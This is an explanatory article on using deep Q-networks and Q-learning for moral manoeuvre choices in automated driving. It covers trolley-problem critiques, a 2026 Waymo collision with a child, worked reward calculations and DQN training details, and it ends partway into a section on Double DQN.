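# Deep Q-networks for moral decisions in automated driving

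## Moral choices in driving and learning by reward

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a computer program that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which action to take in a given situation. It estimates how well things will go after each available action, expresses each estimate as a number, and takes the action with the highest one. In automated driving, the actions are manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or moving over to the left. Many researchers train DQNs in ordinary driving skills, such as keeping a safe gap to the car in front. A smaller group has tried the method on situations where the choice of manoeuvre determines who is at risk of injury.

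Suppose a car is driving along a city street with a van parked on its right and a cyclist in the next lane on its left. A child runs out from behind the van. If the car brakes in its lane, it may still hit the child, though at a lower speed. If it swerves left, it will miss the child but may hit the cyclist. Both are vulnerable road users, meaning people without the protection of a vehicle body, while the car's passengers will probably escape serious injury either way. The choice is a moral one because it decides who bears which risk, and neither the child nor the cyclist has a say in it. The designers of the car's software made that choice in advance, whether or not they realised it.

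### Dilemmas and everyday risk

A dilemma is a situation in which every available action carries a substantial risk of harm to someone. The street with the van becomes one if the car is already too close to stop. Such moments are rare, but drivers allocate small amounts of risk all the time, mostly without noticing, when they choose how fast to pass a pedestrian crossing or how much room to leave a cyclist while overtaking. A car that moves half a metre to the left makes the cyclist on its right slightly safer and the oncoming driver slightly less safe. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, treats both the distance a car keeps from others and, in the extreme case, the choice of whom to hit as part of the question of how to distribute risk fairly among people in traffic.

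Risk depends on the probability of an accident and its severity. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) criticize ethicists and engineers for each neglecting one of these. Ethicists who write about unavoidable crashes treat the crash as certain and argue about severity, while engineers try to minimize the probability and pay little attention to who would get hurt. To find out what laypeople think when both probability and severity matter, Krügel and Uhl showed a German sample a drawing of a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant could move the car left or right in 99 steps, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

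On average, participants put the car closer to whichever neighbouring car held fewer passengers, and the shift grew with the difference in passenger numbers. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone car passenger, although with one person on each side the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.088).

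These results have two limitations. The study included only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly, and its instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved, which is not true of city traffic. The survey is decent evidence that people see lane position as a moral question, but much weaker evidence about where the car ought to drive.

### The trolley objection

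Public debate has mostly focused on the trolley problem rather than on routine cases. In this thought experiment, which goes back to a 1967 essay by Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a car replaces the trolley, and the question is whom the car should kill.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, argues that this picture gets driving wrong. In the trolley case, one person makes a single decision and knows for certain what each option will bring. A car makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities, because its sensors have a limited range, objects block their view, and the scene has already changed by the time the computer has processed the readings. Roff's other main point is that a learning system has no special insight into trolley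 cases. Someone would have to train it on many such cases and specify which outcome counts as right in each. In her words, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." Surveys do not supply that answer either, since they only establish what people think, and morality may require something else.

The trolley case is also physically unlikely, because the car must be unable to avoid a collision yet have enough control left to choose whom it harms. At low speed there may be time to choose, but the harms are then usually unequal, such as a pedestrian's death against a passenger's bruises. At a speed that would kill either of them, the car has hardly any room left to steer.

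Caradisiac's August 2026 article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports that David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth. In his view, an automated car could not, in theory, end up in a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. That seems too strong, because in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in circumstances close to the example of the van.

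*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, with nobody on board, was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The girl had minor injuries. In a statement carried by the Los Angeles Times in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the car braked hard and was doing less than 6 mph at contact. Waymo also said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

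Nothing in these accounts suggests a trolley-style choice between victims. Braking was plainly the right response once the girl came into view. Waymo's comparison covers only what happened from that moment on, but the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating the time before it. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

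A rough calculation shows how much the earlier seconds can matter. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253 units. A car that starts to brake at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 units to lose, so it stops within a shorter distance. The calculation uses Waymo's figures and assumes that the slower car meets the girl at the same distance and brakes equally hard, so it doesn't establish what would have happened in the actual crash. But a difference of 2 mph can decide whether a car hits a child, even though nobody would call it a dilemma. It also matters more in software than in one person's driving habits, because a single setting for speed near schools affects every car that uses it, and NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles ran the same driving system.

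### Driving as a Markov decision process

A choice of speed and a later swerve can be modelled together as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions that follow one another. Time runs in steps of, say, a few tenths of a second. At every step the learning system receives a *state*, a description of the situation, including the car's own speed, the distance to the van and the position of the cyclist. It chooses an *action* from a list, such as keeping its speed, slowing down, braking hard in lane or swerving left. The situation then changes, partly by chance, because a child may or may not appear. The system also receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have assigned to what just happened. Progress might earn a small positive reward, while harm usually earns a negative one. An *episode* is a run from start to finish, for instance until the car has passed the van or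 hit somebody.

Written out, the model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a rule R for the rewards, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor says how much a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. What the system tries to make large is the *return*, the discounted sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode:

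G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives three steps after the next reward counts as 72.9. A *policy* maps each state to an action, and the best policy has the highest expected return. A DQN estimates the *Q-value* of each action in a state, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the best policy.

Using the return matters because an action can be good now but bad overall. Roff illustrates this with a tired author who has a paper to finish. A nap would bring an immediate reward, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early would bring more sleep in total.

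The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still matters. This is hard to satisfy in driving. For example, the car's cameras may detect a child on the pavement half a second before the van hides her. If the state lists only the people the sensors can see at this instant, it is then identical to the state on an empty street, and any policy that depends on the state alone must do the same thing in both cases.

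Roff therefore expects automated cars to use an extended model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system keeps a *belief*, a set of probabilities over what the true situation might be, and updates it with each observation. Computing an exact solution quickly becomes infeasible as the problem grows, so engineers use approximations, which don't guarantee the best policy. A basic DQN keeps no such belief and treats the description it receives as complete.

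### The earlier choice of speed

These terms give a reply to part of the trolley objection. For a system that maximises return, the moral question arises before the child appears, because the possible collision already counts, in discounted form, while the car is approaching the van and the road is still clear.

In a made-up example, a car that slows down before the van loses 1 point of reward for the delay. A child steps out once in every 500 passes. The car always stops in time if it has slowed down, but if it has kept its speed, it hits her three steps after the choice and receives a penalty of H points. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the average discounted penalty for keeping speed is 0.729 × H / 500 points, so slowing down is the better action once H exceeds about 686. With γ = 0.5, H would have to exceed 4,000. The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but choosing it and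 the rewards determines how much delay is acceptable to spare a child an injury, even in ordinary driving with no trolley-style dilemma.

The reply only partly answers Roff. She is correct that people have to say what counts as right before the mathematics can do anything, because the designers choose H and γ. She also recommends much the same thing as the reply, that the debate should turn to the objectives engineers choose and how they trade them off. But she overreaches in treating dilemmas as a mere distraction. Krügel and Uhl note that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents will be unavoidable. Even a cautious policy will occasionally reach a state in which every action may hurt someone, and it still has to return an action. In a DQN, the same rewards that set the speed past the van also determine that action.

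### The decision module and the ways to build it

In a typical automated car, perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The decision module then picks a manoeuvre, such as "brake in lane", which vehicle control translates into brake pressure and steering angle many times a second. A DQN of the kind described above is only the decision module, so it cannot respond to a cyclist that perception has missed or brake harder than the tyres allow.

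Engineers can build this middle part in several ways. They can write rules for what the car does in each type of situation. They can give a planning program a known model, including the probabilities and penalties, and have it calculate the best course of action. Or they can have a system learn from reward, without being given the rules or probabilities, by trying actions to find out which ones lead to high returns.

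Learning by trial and error involves many mistakes. Roff cites a team at Carnegie Mellon University that let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it would learn to navigate. Researchers can't let a car hit pedestrians so that it learns to avoid them, so research on moral driving decisions relies heavily on simulators.

### Where the method came from

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, a procedure for learning Q-values from experience, in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. In its basic form, it keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network and trained it to play Atari video games from screen images. Their 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the work to 49 games. Driving researchers adopted the design, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous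 Driving* (2025) describes one use of it for controlling a car's motion along its lane. Moral cases entered the wider field of reward learning early on. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses a toy road on which the learner should avoid injured cats. In *TrolleyMod v1.0*, which appeared a month before Roff's essay, Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018) presented a platform for simulating trolley scenes, with an interface for learning agents. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025) applied a DQN to ethical driving decisions in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent on a utilitarian and a Kantian reward, but they used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

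## Q-learning, step by step

When the problem is small, the table version of Q-learning can be worked out by hand. Three states are enough to show how a penalty for hitting a child can change a car's speed before any child is in sight.

### The parked-van example

A car approaches the parked van at 50 km/h and nobody is visible. This is state P. The car can keep its speed, which earns 1 point for progress, or slow down, which earns nothing. A child then steps out with probability 0.1. The car is now in state F (fast) if it kept its speed and in state S (slow) if it slowed down. If no child appears, the episode ends.

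In F and S the car can either brake in its lane and perhaps hit the child, or swerve left and perhaps hit the cyclist. The episode ends after either manoeuvre, and the car loses 100 points for any hit.

| State | Chance that braking hits the child | Chance that swerving hits the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| F (fast) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| S (slow) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

These numbers are invented and unrelated to the earlier calculation about 500 passes. The risks are much higher than on a real street to keep the arithmetic short. The discount factor γ is 1, so a later penalty counts in full. Setting the same 100-point penalty for the child and the cyclist is a moral assumption, and other designers might choose differently.

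### Q-values and the Bellman equation

A Q-value is the expected return from taking one action in one state and following the best policy from then on. Q\* denotes the true Q-values, as opposed to a learner's estimates. More than one policy can be optimal, but Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that Q\* is the same for all of them.

In F and S the episode ends after one action, so the Q-value is the chance of a hit times −100. That gives −60 for braking and −30 for swerving in F, and −5 for braking and −20 for swerving in S. The car should therefore swerve at full speed and brake after slowing down.

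In P, keeping speed earns 1 point and leads one time in ten to F, where the best action is worth −30, so keeping speed is worth 1 + 0.1 × (−30) = −2. Slowing earns 0 and leads one time in ten to S, where the best action is worth −5, so slowing is worth 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The best policy is therefore to slow down before the van and brake if the child appears. A car that follows this policy hits someone in 5 of every 1,000 passes, compared with 30 for a car that keeps its speed and then swerves.

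The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states the same calculation for any Markov decision process:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The sum Σ runs over every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability P(s′ | s, a), which is unrelated to the state called P. The equation takes the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′ because a Q-value assumes the best action at every later step. This is why the −60 for braking in F did not affect the values for P.

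The equation defines each Q-value in terms of other Q-values. In the parked-van example, one can start at the end and work backwards. In many problems, though, a state can lead back to itself. One can instead start with any numbers, compute the right-hand side for every state-action pair, put the results in the table and repeat. If γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, call this procedure Q-value iteration. It requires the probabilities and rewards in advance, which a learning system does not have.

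### Learning from single outcomes

Q-learning gets round this by using what actually happened in place of the average over what might happen. After each step it changes one entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old entry. Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the state the car was in and the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, a new estimate of the return based on this one experience. The bracketed term is the target minus the old estimate, and the *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of this difference is added to the old estimate. If the episode has ended, there is no next state, so the target is r.

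The target consists mostly of another entry in the same table, which may itself be wrong. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It lets the system learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.1. Watkins and Dayan's version of the method doesn't require each step to start where the last one ended, so the simulator can start the first run in F, with the child already in the road. The next two runs start in P, and the child steps out both times.

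| Run | State and action | What happens | Old estimate | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, swerve | The car hits the cyclist | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| 2 | P, keep speed | The child steps out | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | F, brake | The car hits the child | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| 3 | P, keep speed | The child steps out | +0.1 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −0.81 |

In run 2, the estimate for keeping speed into F rises to +0.1, even though the car recently hit a cyclist there. This happens because the target uses the highest estimate among the actions available in F. Swerving there stands at −10, but the car has never braked there, so braking still counts as 0 and the maximum is 0. The maximum falls to −10 only after braking has gone wrong as well. The next time the car keeps its speed into F, the estimate for doing so drops to −0.81. Slowing down, still at 0, now has the higher estimate.

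The penalty for a crash thus spreads backwards through the table to the choices that led up to it, but it gets past a state only when every action there has a poor value. A single untried manoeuvre with a starting value of 0 is enough to block it. The penalty also spreads slowly. If the simulator takes five steps per second, a three-second approach to a crash contains 15 actions. When updates follow the order of driving, each run moves the penalty back by one action at most, so the crash cannot affect the value of the earliest action before the fifteenth run.

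Once the estimate for slowing has reached its true value of −0.5, the car has good reason to slow down only if 1 + 0.1 × (value of F) is below −0.5, which means the value of F must be below −15. Starting from zero with α = 0.1, the estimate for braking falls below −15 after three tries on average and the estimate for swerving after seven. Since the child steps out in one pass out of ten, those ten tries take about 100 passes at full speed. Most of these passes are uneventful, and each uneventful pass moves the estimate for keeping speed towards +1. Starting from zero, that estimate reaches 0.65 after ten uneventful passes.

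### Exploration

A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is called *greedy*, and it can keep choosing a worse action. Suppose a few unlucky runs have pushed the estimate for slowing down to −3, although its true value is −0.5, so that keeping speed, at −2, now looks better. If the car keeps its speed from then on, it collects no more evidence about slowing down and may never correct the estimate.

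The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration. The system takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks an available action at random with probability ε. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the car takes the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time. In the other 5% it may swerve towards a cyclist, so this kind of exploration is acceptable only in a simulator.

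Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, distinguish exploration that fades from exploration that persists. In one fading scheme, ε equals a constant below 1, divided by the number of visits to the state so far. In any state it keeps visiting, the learner never stops trying every action, but it explores less and less often, and its behaviour approaches the greedy policy. It also adapts more and more slowly if conditions change. Singh and colleagues also mention that some purely greedy learners have done very well, including a champion backgammon program, but greedy learning doesn't in general lead to the best policy.

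### Why Q-learning is off-policy

While it explores, the car may take a random action in F, but the update for P still uses the best entry in F. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, meaning it estimates the values of the best policy while the car follows a different one. Even a car that chose every manoeuvre at random could supply suitable experience.

SARSA is a close relative that lacks this property. Its name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The rule is

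Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the action that the learner really takes in s′, random or not. SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning that it estimates how well things go under the learner's own behaviour, with its exploratory blunders included.

In the parked-van example with ε fixed at 0.2, the car takes the worse action one time in ten. Arriving in F is then worth 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−60) = −33 rather than −30, and arriving in S is worth −6.5 rather than −5. SARSA's values for P settle around −2.3 for keeping speed and −0.65 for slowing. Slowing still has the higher value, by a slightly larger margin than under Q-learning. If the penalty for a hit were 39 points instead of 100, keeping speed would have a slightly higher value than slowing under Q-learning, but a slightly lower one under SARSA.

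Singh and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a robot in a dangerous environment. If the robot can never stop exploring, some of its experiments will end badly, so an on-policy learner tends to avoid places where experiments are dangerous. In their three-state problem, the better action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. When the learner explores half the time, the order reverses, and the alternative is worth 58.8 compared with 58.6 for the first action.

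Q-learning is more suitable than SARSA for a car that trains in a simulator and stops exploring before it goes on the road, because the finished car isn't meant to swerve at random. However, Q-learning estimates each action's value on the assumption that the car will make the best choice at every later step. SARSA is more cautious, which would suit a car that sometimes doesn't take its best action.

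### The convergence theorem

Watkins had outlined a proof in his thesis that Q-learning finds the true values, and Watkins and Dayan worked it out in full. Their theorem says that, with probability 1, every entry in the table approaches Q\*(s, a) as the number of updates grows without limit. It has these conditions:

- The problem is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
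- A table stores a separate number for every pair of state and action.
- The rewards are bounded, so no penalty is infinite.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The main theorem also assumes a discount factor γ below 1. Watkins and Dayan extend the theorem to γ = 1 for problems, such as the parked-van example, in which the learner is certain to reach an end state eventually.

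Endless tries are a demanding requirement, but Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee the best policy with fewer, because outcomes are partly random. The example shows why the condition on learning rates is needed. Suppose all entries are correct, with keeping speed at −2 and slowing at −0.5, and α stays at 0.1. Each quiet pass at full speed closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and +1. After seven quiet passes in a row, which have a probability of 0.48, the estimate for keeping speed is about −0.43, higher than the estimate for slowing. With a fixed learning rate, a run of quiet passes can therefore outweigh the earlier passes in which the child appeared.

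Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on avoid this, because each new experience counts for less as evidence builds up. The squares of these rates have a finite sum, which limits the noise. The rates add up to infinity, so the estimates can still move any distance from a bad starting value. Rates that shrink much faster, such as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, have a finite sum and could leave an estimate short of the correct value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the theorem along these lines, saying that the Bellman equation has only one solution for the table to approach and that the diminishing steps control the randomness of the samples.

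Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. The learner records each step it has taken on a card, with the state, action, reward and next state, and stacks the cards in order with the newest on top. To "play" an action in some state, the player searches down the deck for the first card that matches both, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is that step's learning rate. If the coin lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below it in the deck. Otherwise, the player continues searching down the deck. The bottom card holds the starting values. Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the Q-table equal the best attainable values in this game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real problem, so the table approaches the true Q-values.

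There is little reason to doubt the result. Zhang (2025) recounts in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that published proofs about learning algorithms have sometimes contained serious errors. He therefore formalized a version of the Q-learning theorem in Lean 4, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. His version is narrower than the 1992 theorem because it assumes that the learner chooses its actions by one fixed policy, so it does not cover an ε-greedy policy, which changes whenever the table does.

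### The best policy for which reward?

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that if the values in the table converge, the greedy policy becomes optimal in the limit. It is optimal only for the reward that the designers wrote down. In the parked-van example, slowing is the better action if the penalty for a hit is more than 40 points. With a penalty of 30 points, keeping speed is worth 0.1 and slowing −0.15, so the same theorem guarantees that Q-learning will learn to keep speed, which hits six times as many people as slowing.

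The guarantee also applies only in a limit that no training run reaches, so it matters how fast the errors shrink. Nanda and Chen prove that the number of steps needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as much experience. The example shows where such a rule comes from. Even with the correct values for F, a single pass at full speed yields a target of +1 or −29, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The average of n passes has a standard error of 9/√n. Reducing this to 0.75, half the difference between keeping speed and slowing, takes 144 passes, and halving it again takes 576 in total.

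Nanda and Chen's result applies to a smoothed exploration rule, in which the chance of choosing an action changes gradually with its estimated value. They knew of no such analysis for exact ε-greedy exploration, the rule that the original DQN used. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) has since provided bounds for another smoothed version of ε-greedy. These bounds help explain how learning time grows, but an engineer can't use any of them to determine when a particular car has had enough training.

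The table itself is another problem. Suppose a state describes the street by ten numbers, such as the speeds and positions of the car, the child and the cyclist, each rounded to one of 20 levels. There are then 20¹⁰ states, about 10 trillion, and the car would have to try every manoeuvre many times in each. Experience in one state also does not directly update the entries for neighbouring states, so a car that had learned to slow down at 50 km/h would have to learn this again at 52 if the two speeds fell on different levels. A neural network can use experience from one state in similar ones, but the convergence theorem no longer applies, and Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

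## How a deep network replaces the table

Even with a coarser grid, the table is too large to fill by trial and error. Suppose the state describes each nearby road user by distance in ten levels, direction in eight, speed in five and type in four (pedestrian, cyclist, car or lorry). That makes 10 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,600 combinations for one road user and about 4.1 billion for three. Ten levels for the car's own speed bring the total to 41 billion states. Vakili and colleagues let their car choose among nine combinations of steering, braking and accelerating, so its table would need 369 billion entries. At five decisions per second, a car would take more than 2,300 years to try each entry once.

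The same grid is too coarse for driving. If the ten distance levels cover 50 metres, a child 11 metres away and a child 14 metres away fall into the same cell, so the table has one number for both. Yet a car braking hard (8 m/s²) from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres, so it would hit the first child but stop before reaching the second.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it totally impractical to estimate Q-values separately for every situation. They instead used *function approximation*, which computes Q-values with a formula that has adjustable weights, in their case a neural network.

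### State in, one Q-value per action out

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Units in the last layer pass on negative sums unchanged, since Q-values can be negative. The symbol θ stands for all the weights, and Q(s, a; θ) is the Q-value that the network computes for action a in state s.

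Mnih and colleagues' network takes only the state as input and has one output per action, so a single run gives the Q-values of all actions in that state. For a car with nine manoeuvres, the network outputs nine Q-values. If the action were also an input, the computer would have to run the network once per action.

Atari screens are images, so networks that process them use convolutional layers to scan for local patterns. When perception has already produced a list of objects, fully connected layers are enough. Vakili and colleagues used three, with 256 units each. For a state of 40 numbers, a network of that size has about 144,000 weights, which replace the table's 369 billion entries.

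A deep Q-network has fewer weights than there are states, so all states share the same weights. An update after a crash at 50 km/h therefore usually lowers the estimated value of keeping speed at 52 km/h too. The same update can also change estimates that were already correct in unrelated states.

### The loss function

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's estimates are from their targets. For a DQN it is the average squared difference over a set of recorded steps:

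L(θ) = average of [y − Q(s, a; θ)]², where y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The target y has the same form as in table-based Q-learning, but the value of the next state comes from a *target network*, which uses an older copy of the weights, θ⁻.

A gradient step changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The calculation treats y as a constant, although y also comes from a network. Otherwise, if the estimate for keeping speed past the van were too high, training could reduce the loss by raising the value of the dangerous state F to match it. With y fixed, training has to move the estimate for the earlier choice towards the later evidence. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), add that fixed targets turn training into a series of well-defined optimisation problems.

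As in the table version, y equals r when a crash ends the episode, because no next state follows. The program stores a yes-or-no marker with each step to record whether the episode ended there. If a programming error dropped the marker, the target would include the network's output for a state after the crash. The car never acts from that state and the network never trains on it, so the output would be arbitrary. If it added 20 to the target, a penalty of 100 would become 80.

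### One training cycle

Training repeats the following cycle, usually hundreds of thousands of times or more:

1. The program reads the current state s from the simulator.
2. It picks an action a by the ε-greedy rule.
3. The simulator carries out the action and returns the reward r and the next state s′.
4. The program stores s, a, r, s′ and the end-of-episode marker in the *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. When the buffer is full, the newest step overwrites the oldest.
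5. It draws a random batch of steps from the buffer, typically 32 or 64.
6. It computes a target y for each step in the batch with the target network.
7. It takes one gradient step on the weights θ.
8. After a fixed number of steps, it copies θ into θ⁻.

Some programs update less often than they take a driving step. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative to the last step, a soft copy that moves θ⁻ a little towards θ at every update. After training, the program only reads the state and chooses the best action.

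### A target worked out by hand

In the parked-van example, γ is 1. Suppose the target network currently gives −50 for braking and −20 for swerving in F, the state in which the car is going fast and the child has stepped out. A batch might contain these steps:

| Stored step | Reward | Next state | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, keep speed, child steps out | 1 | F | 1 + max(−50, −20) = −19 |
| P, keep speed, no child | 1 | none | 1 |
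| F, swerve, car hits the cyclist | −100 | none | −100 |

If the current network gives +0.5 for keeping speed in P, the first step has an error of −19.5 and the second an error of +0.5. Both targets belong to the same state and action, so no single estimate can match both. The squared loss is smallest at their average. With a child in one pass out of ten, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1. The true value is −2, and the remaining error comes from the target network, which estimates F at −20 instead of −30.

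Squaring the error therefore matters, because expected return is an average. However, in 2015 Mnih and colleagues limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1, which made training more stable. With this limit, a distant target changes the estimate no more than a target 1 point away. This reverses the policy in the parked-van example. When the car swerves in F, it hits the cyclist three times in ten, and each hit counts as an error of only −1. The seven harmless outcomes move the estimate back up towards 0. The two effects balance at about −0.43, far from the true value of −30. The estimate is then about 0.96 for keeping speed and just below 0 for slowing down, so the car learns to keep its speed.

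Dividing every reward by 100 avoids the problem. The best policy stays the same, but the errors become small enough that the limit no longer affects the averages.

Mnih and colleagues also limited rewards to between −1 and 1, so that the same settings would work in games with very different scores. They acknowledged that the program then can't distinguish rewards of different sizes. This would be a bad default for a car, since a scratched bumper and a child's death could both count as −1.

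### Why the buffer and the older copy help

The replay buffer mainly addresses problems caused by the order of the data. At five steps per second, a car records almost the same street many times in a row, and a network trained on those steps in order would fit the present street at the expense of others. There is also a feedback loop, because a network that currently favours swerving left gets most of its new experience from the left lane, and that experience shapes the next update. Random draws from the buffer mix old and new steps from many episodes. They also let one step contribute to many updates, which saves simulator time.

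Replay works only with an off-policy method such as Q-learning, because the stored steps come from older policies. Standard replay samples all stored steps with equal probability. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a method that replays important steps more often.

The target network addresses the problem that each weight update also moves the targets. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and computes the only Q-value in each state as w times an input, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the next. All rewards are 0, so the right weight is 0. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for the first state is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. An update raises w to bring the estimate closer to the target, but this raises the target by almost twice as much as the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and passes 100 after 50 updates.

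An older copy holds the target at 1.98 until the next refresh, when it rises to about 3.92. That slows the growth but does not stop it. The growth stops here if the network also trains on the second state, where the episode ends with a reward of 0. If each update uses both steps, w shrinks by about 30% each time. A buffer that contains both parts of the journey makes such updates likely.

The 2013 program had a replay buffer but computed its targets with the current weights, and the 2015 version added the target network. Mnih and colleagues then trained versions with and without each component for 10 million frames, at three learning rates, and found that removing them lowered the scores. The full version beat the best existing learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. These results are strong evidence that the combination works in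 games, but they prove nothing about convergence.

### Typical settings

Ronecker and Zhu (2023), in *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, trained a DQN to choose lane changes on a simulated highway. Their settings are similar to those that Vakili and colleagues used for moral decisions:

| Setting | What it controls | Ronecker and Zhu | Vakili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
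| Layers | How complicated a pattern the network can fit | 3, with 50 units each | 3, with 256 units each |
| Learning rate | How far one update moves the weights | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Discount factor γ | How much later rewards count | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Buffer size | How many past steps stay available | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Batch size | How many steps one update averages over | 32 | 64 |
| Target refresh | How long the target network stays frozen | 20,000 | 1,000 updates |
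| Exploration rate ε | How often the car acts at random | 1 to 0.1 over 150,000 steps | 1 to 0.05 over 400,000 steps |

Ronecker and Zhu list an "update frequency" of 20,000 without specifying what is updated, but it is most likely the target network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 steps as an example, with a buffer of about a million.

The discount factor applies per step, so its effect depends on how often the car decides. With γ = 0.99 and five decisions per second, a crash three seconds away counts for 86% of its penalty, and one 14 seconds away counts for about half. At 20 decisions per second, a crash only 3.5 seconds away counts for about half. Making the car decide more often without raising γ therefore makes it more short-sighted. Vakili and colleagues found that a low γ favoured immediate collision avoidance over longer-term aims, while a very high one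 sometimes made the car so cautious that it hardly made progress. They don't give the γ values.

At five steps per second, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about five and a half hours of driving. Once it is full, new steps replace the oldest.

No theory supplies these numbers, so Mnih and colleagues chose theirs by an informal search on five games, and Ronecker and Zhu compared combinations in preliminary tests. Ronecker and Zhu's results still swung up and down during training, which they attribute to the lack of a fixed target. They therefore kept the best-performing policy from each run instead of the last one. This is common practice, but it means a car's final behaviour depends partly on when its designers tested it and what they measured.

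### Double, dueling and distributional DQN

Double DQN changes the target. The ordinary target uses one set of weights both to choose the best next action and to value it, which tends to make the values too high. Double DQN lets the current network choose and the target network value the choice:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

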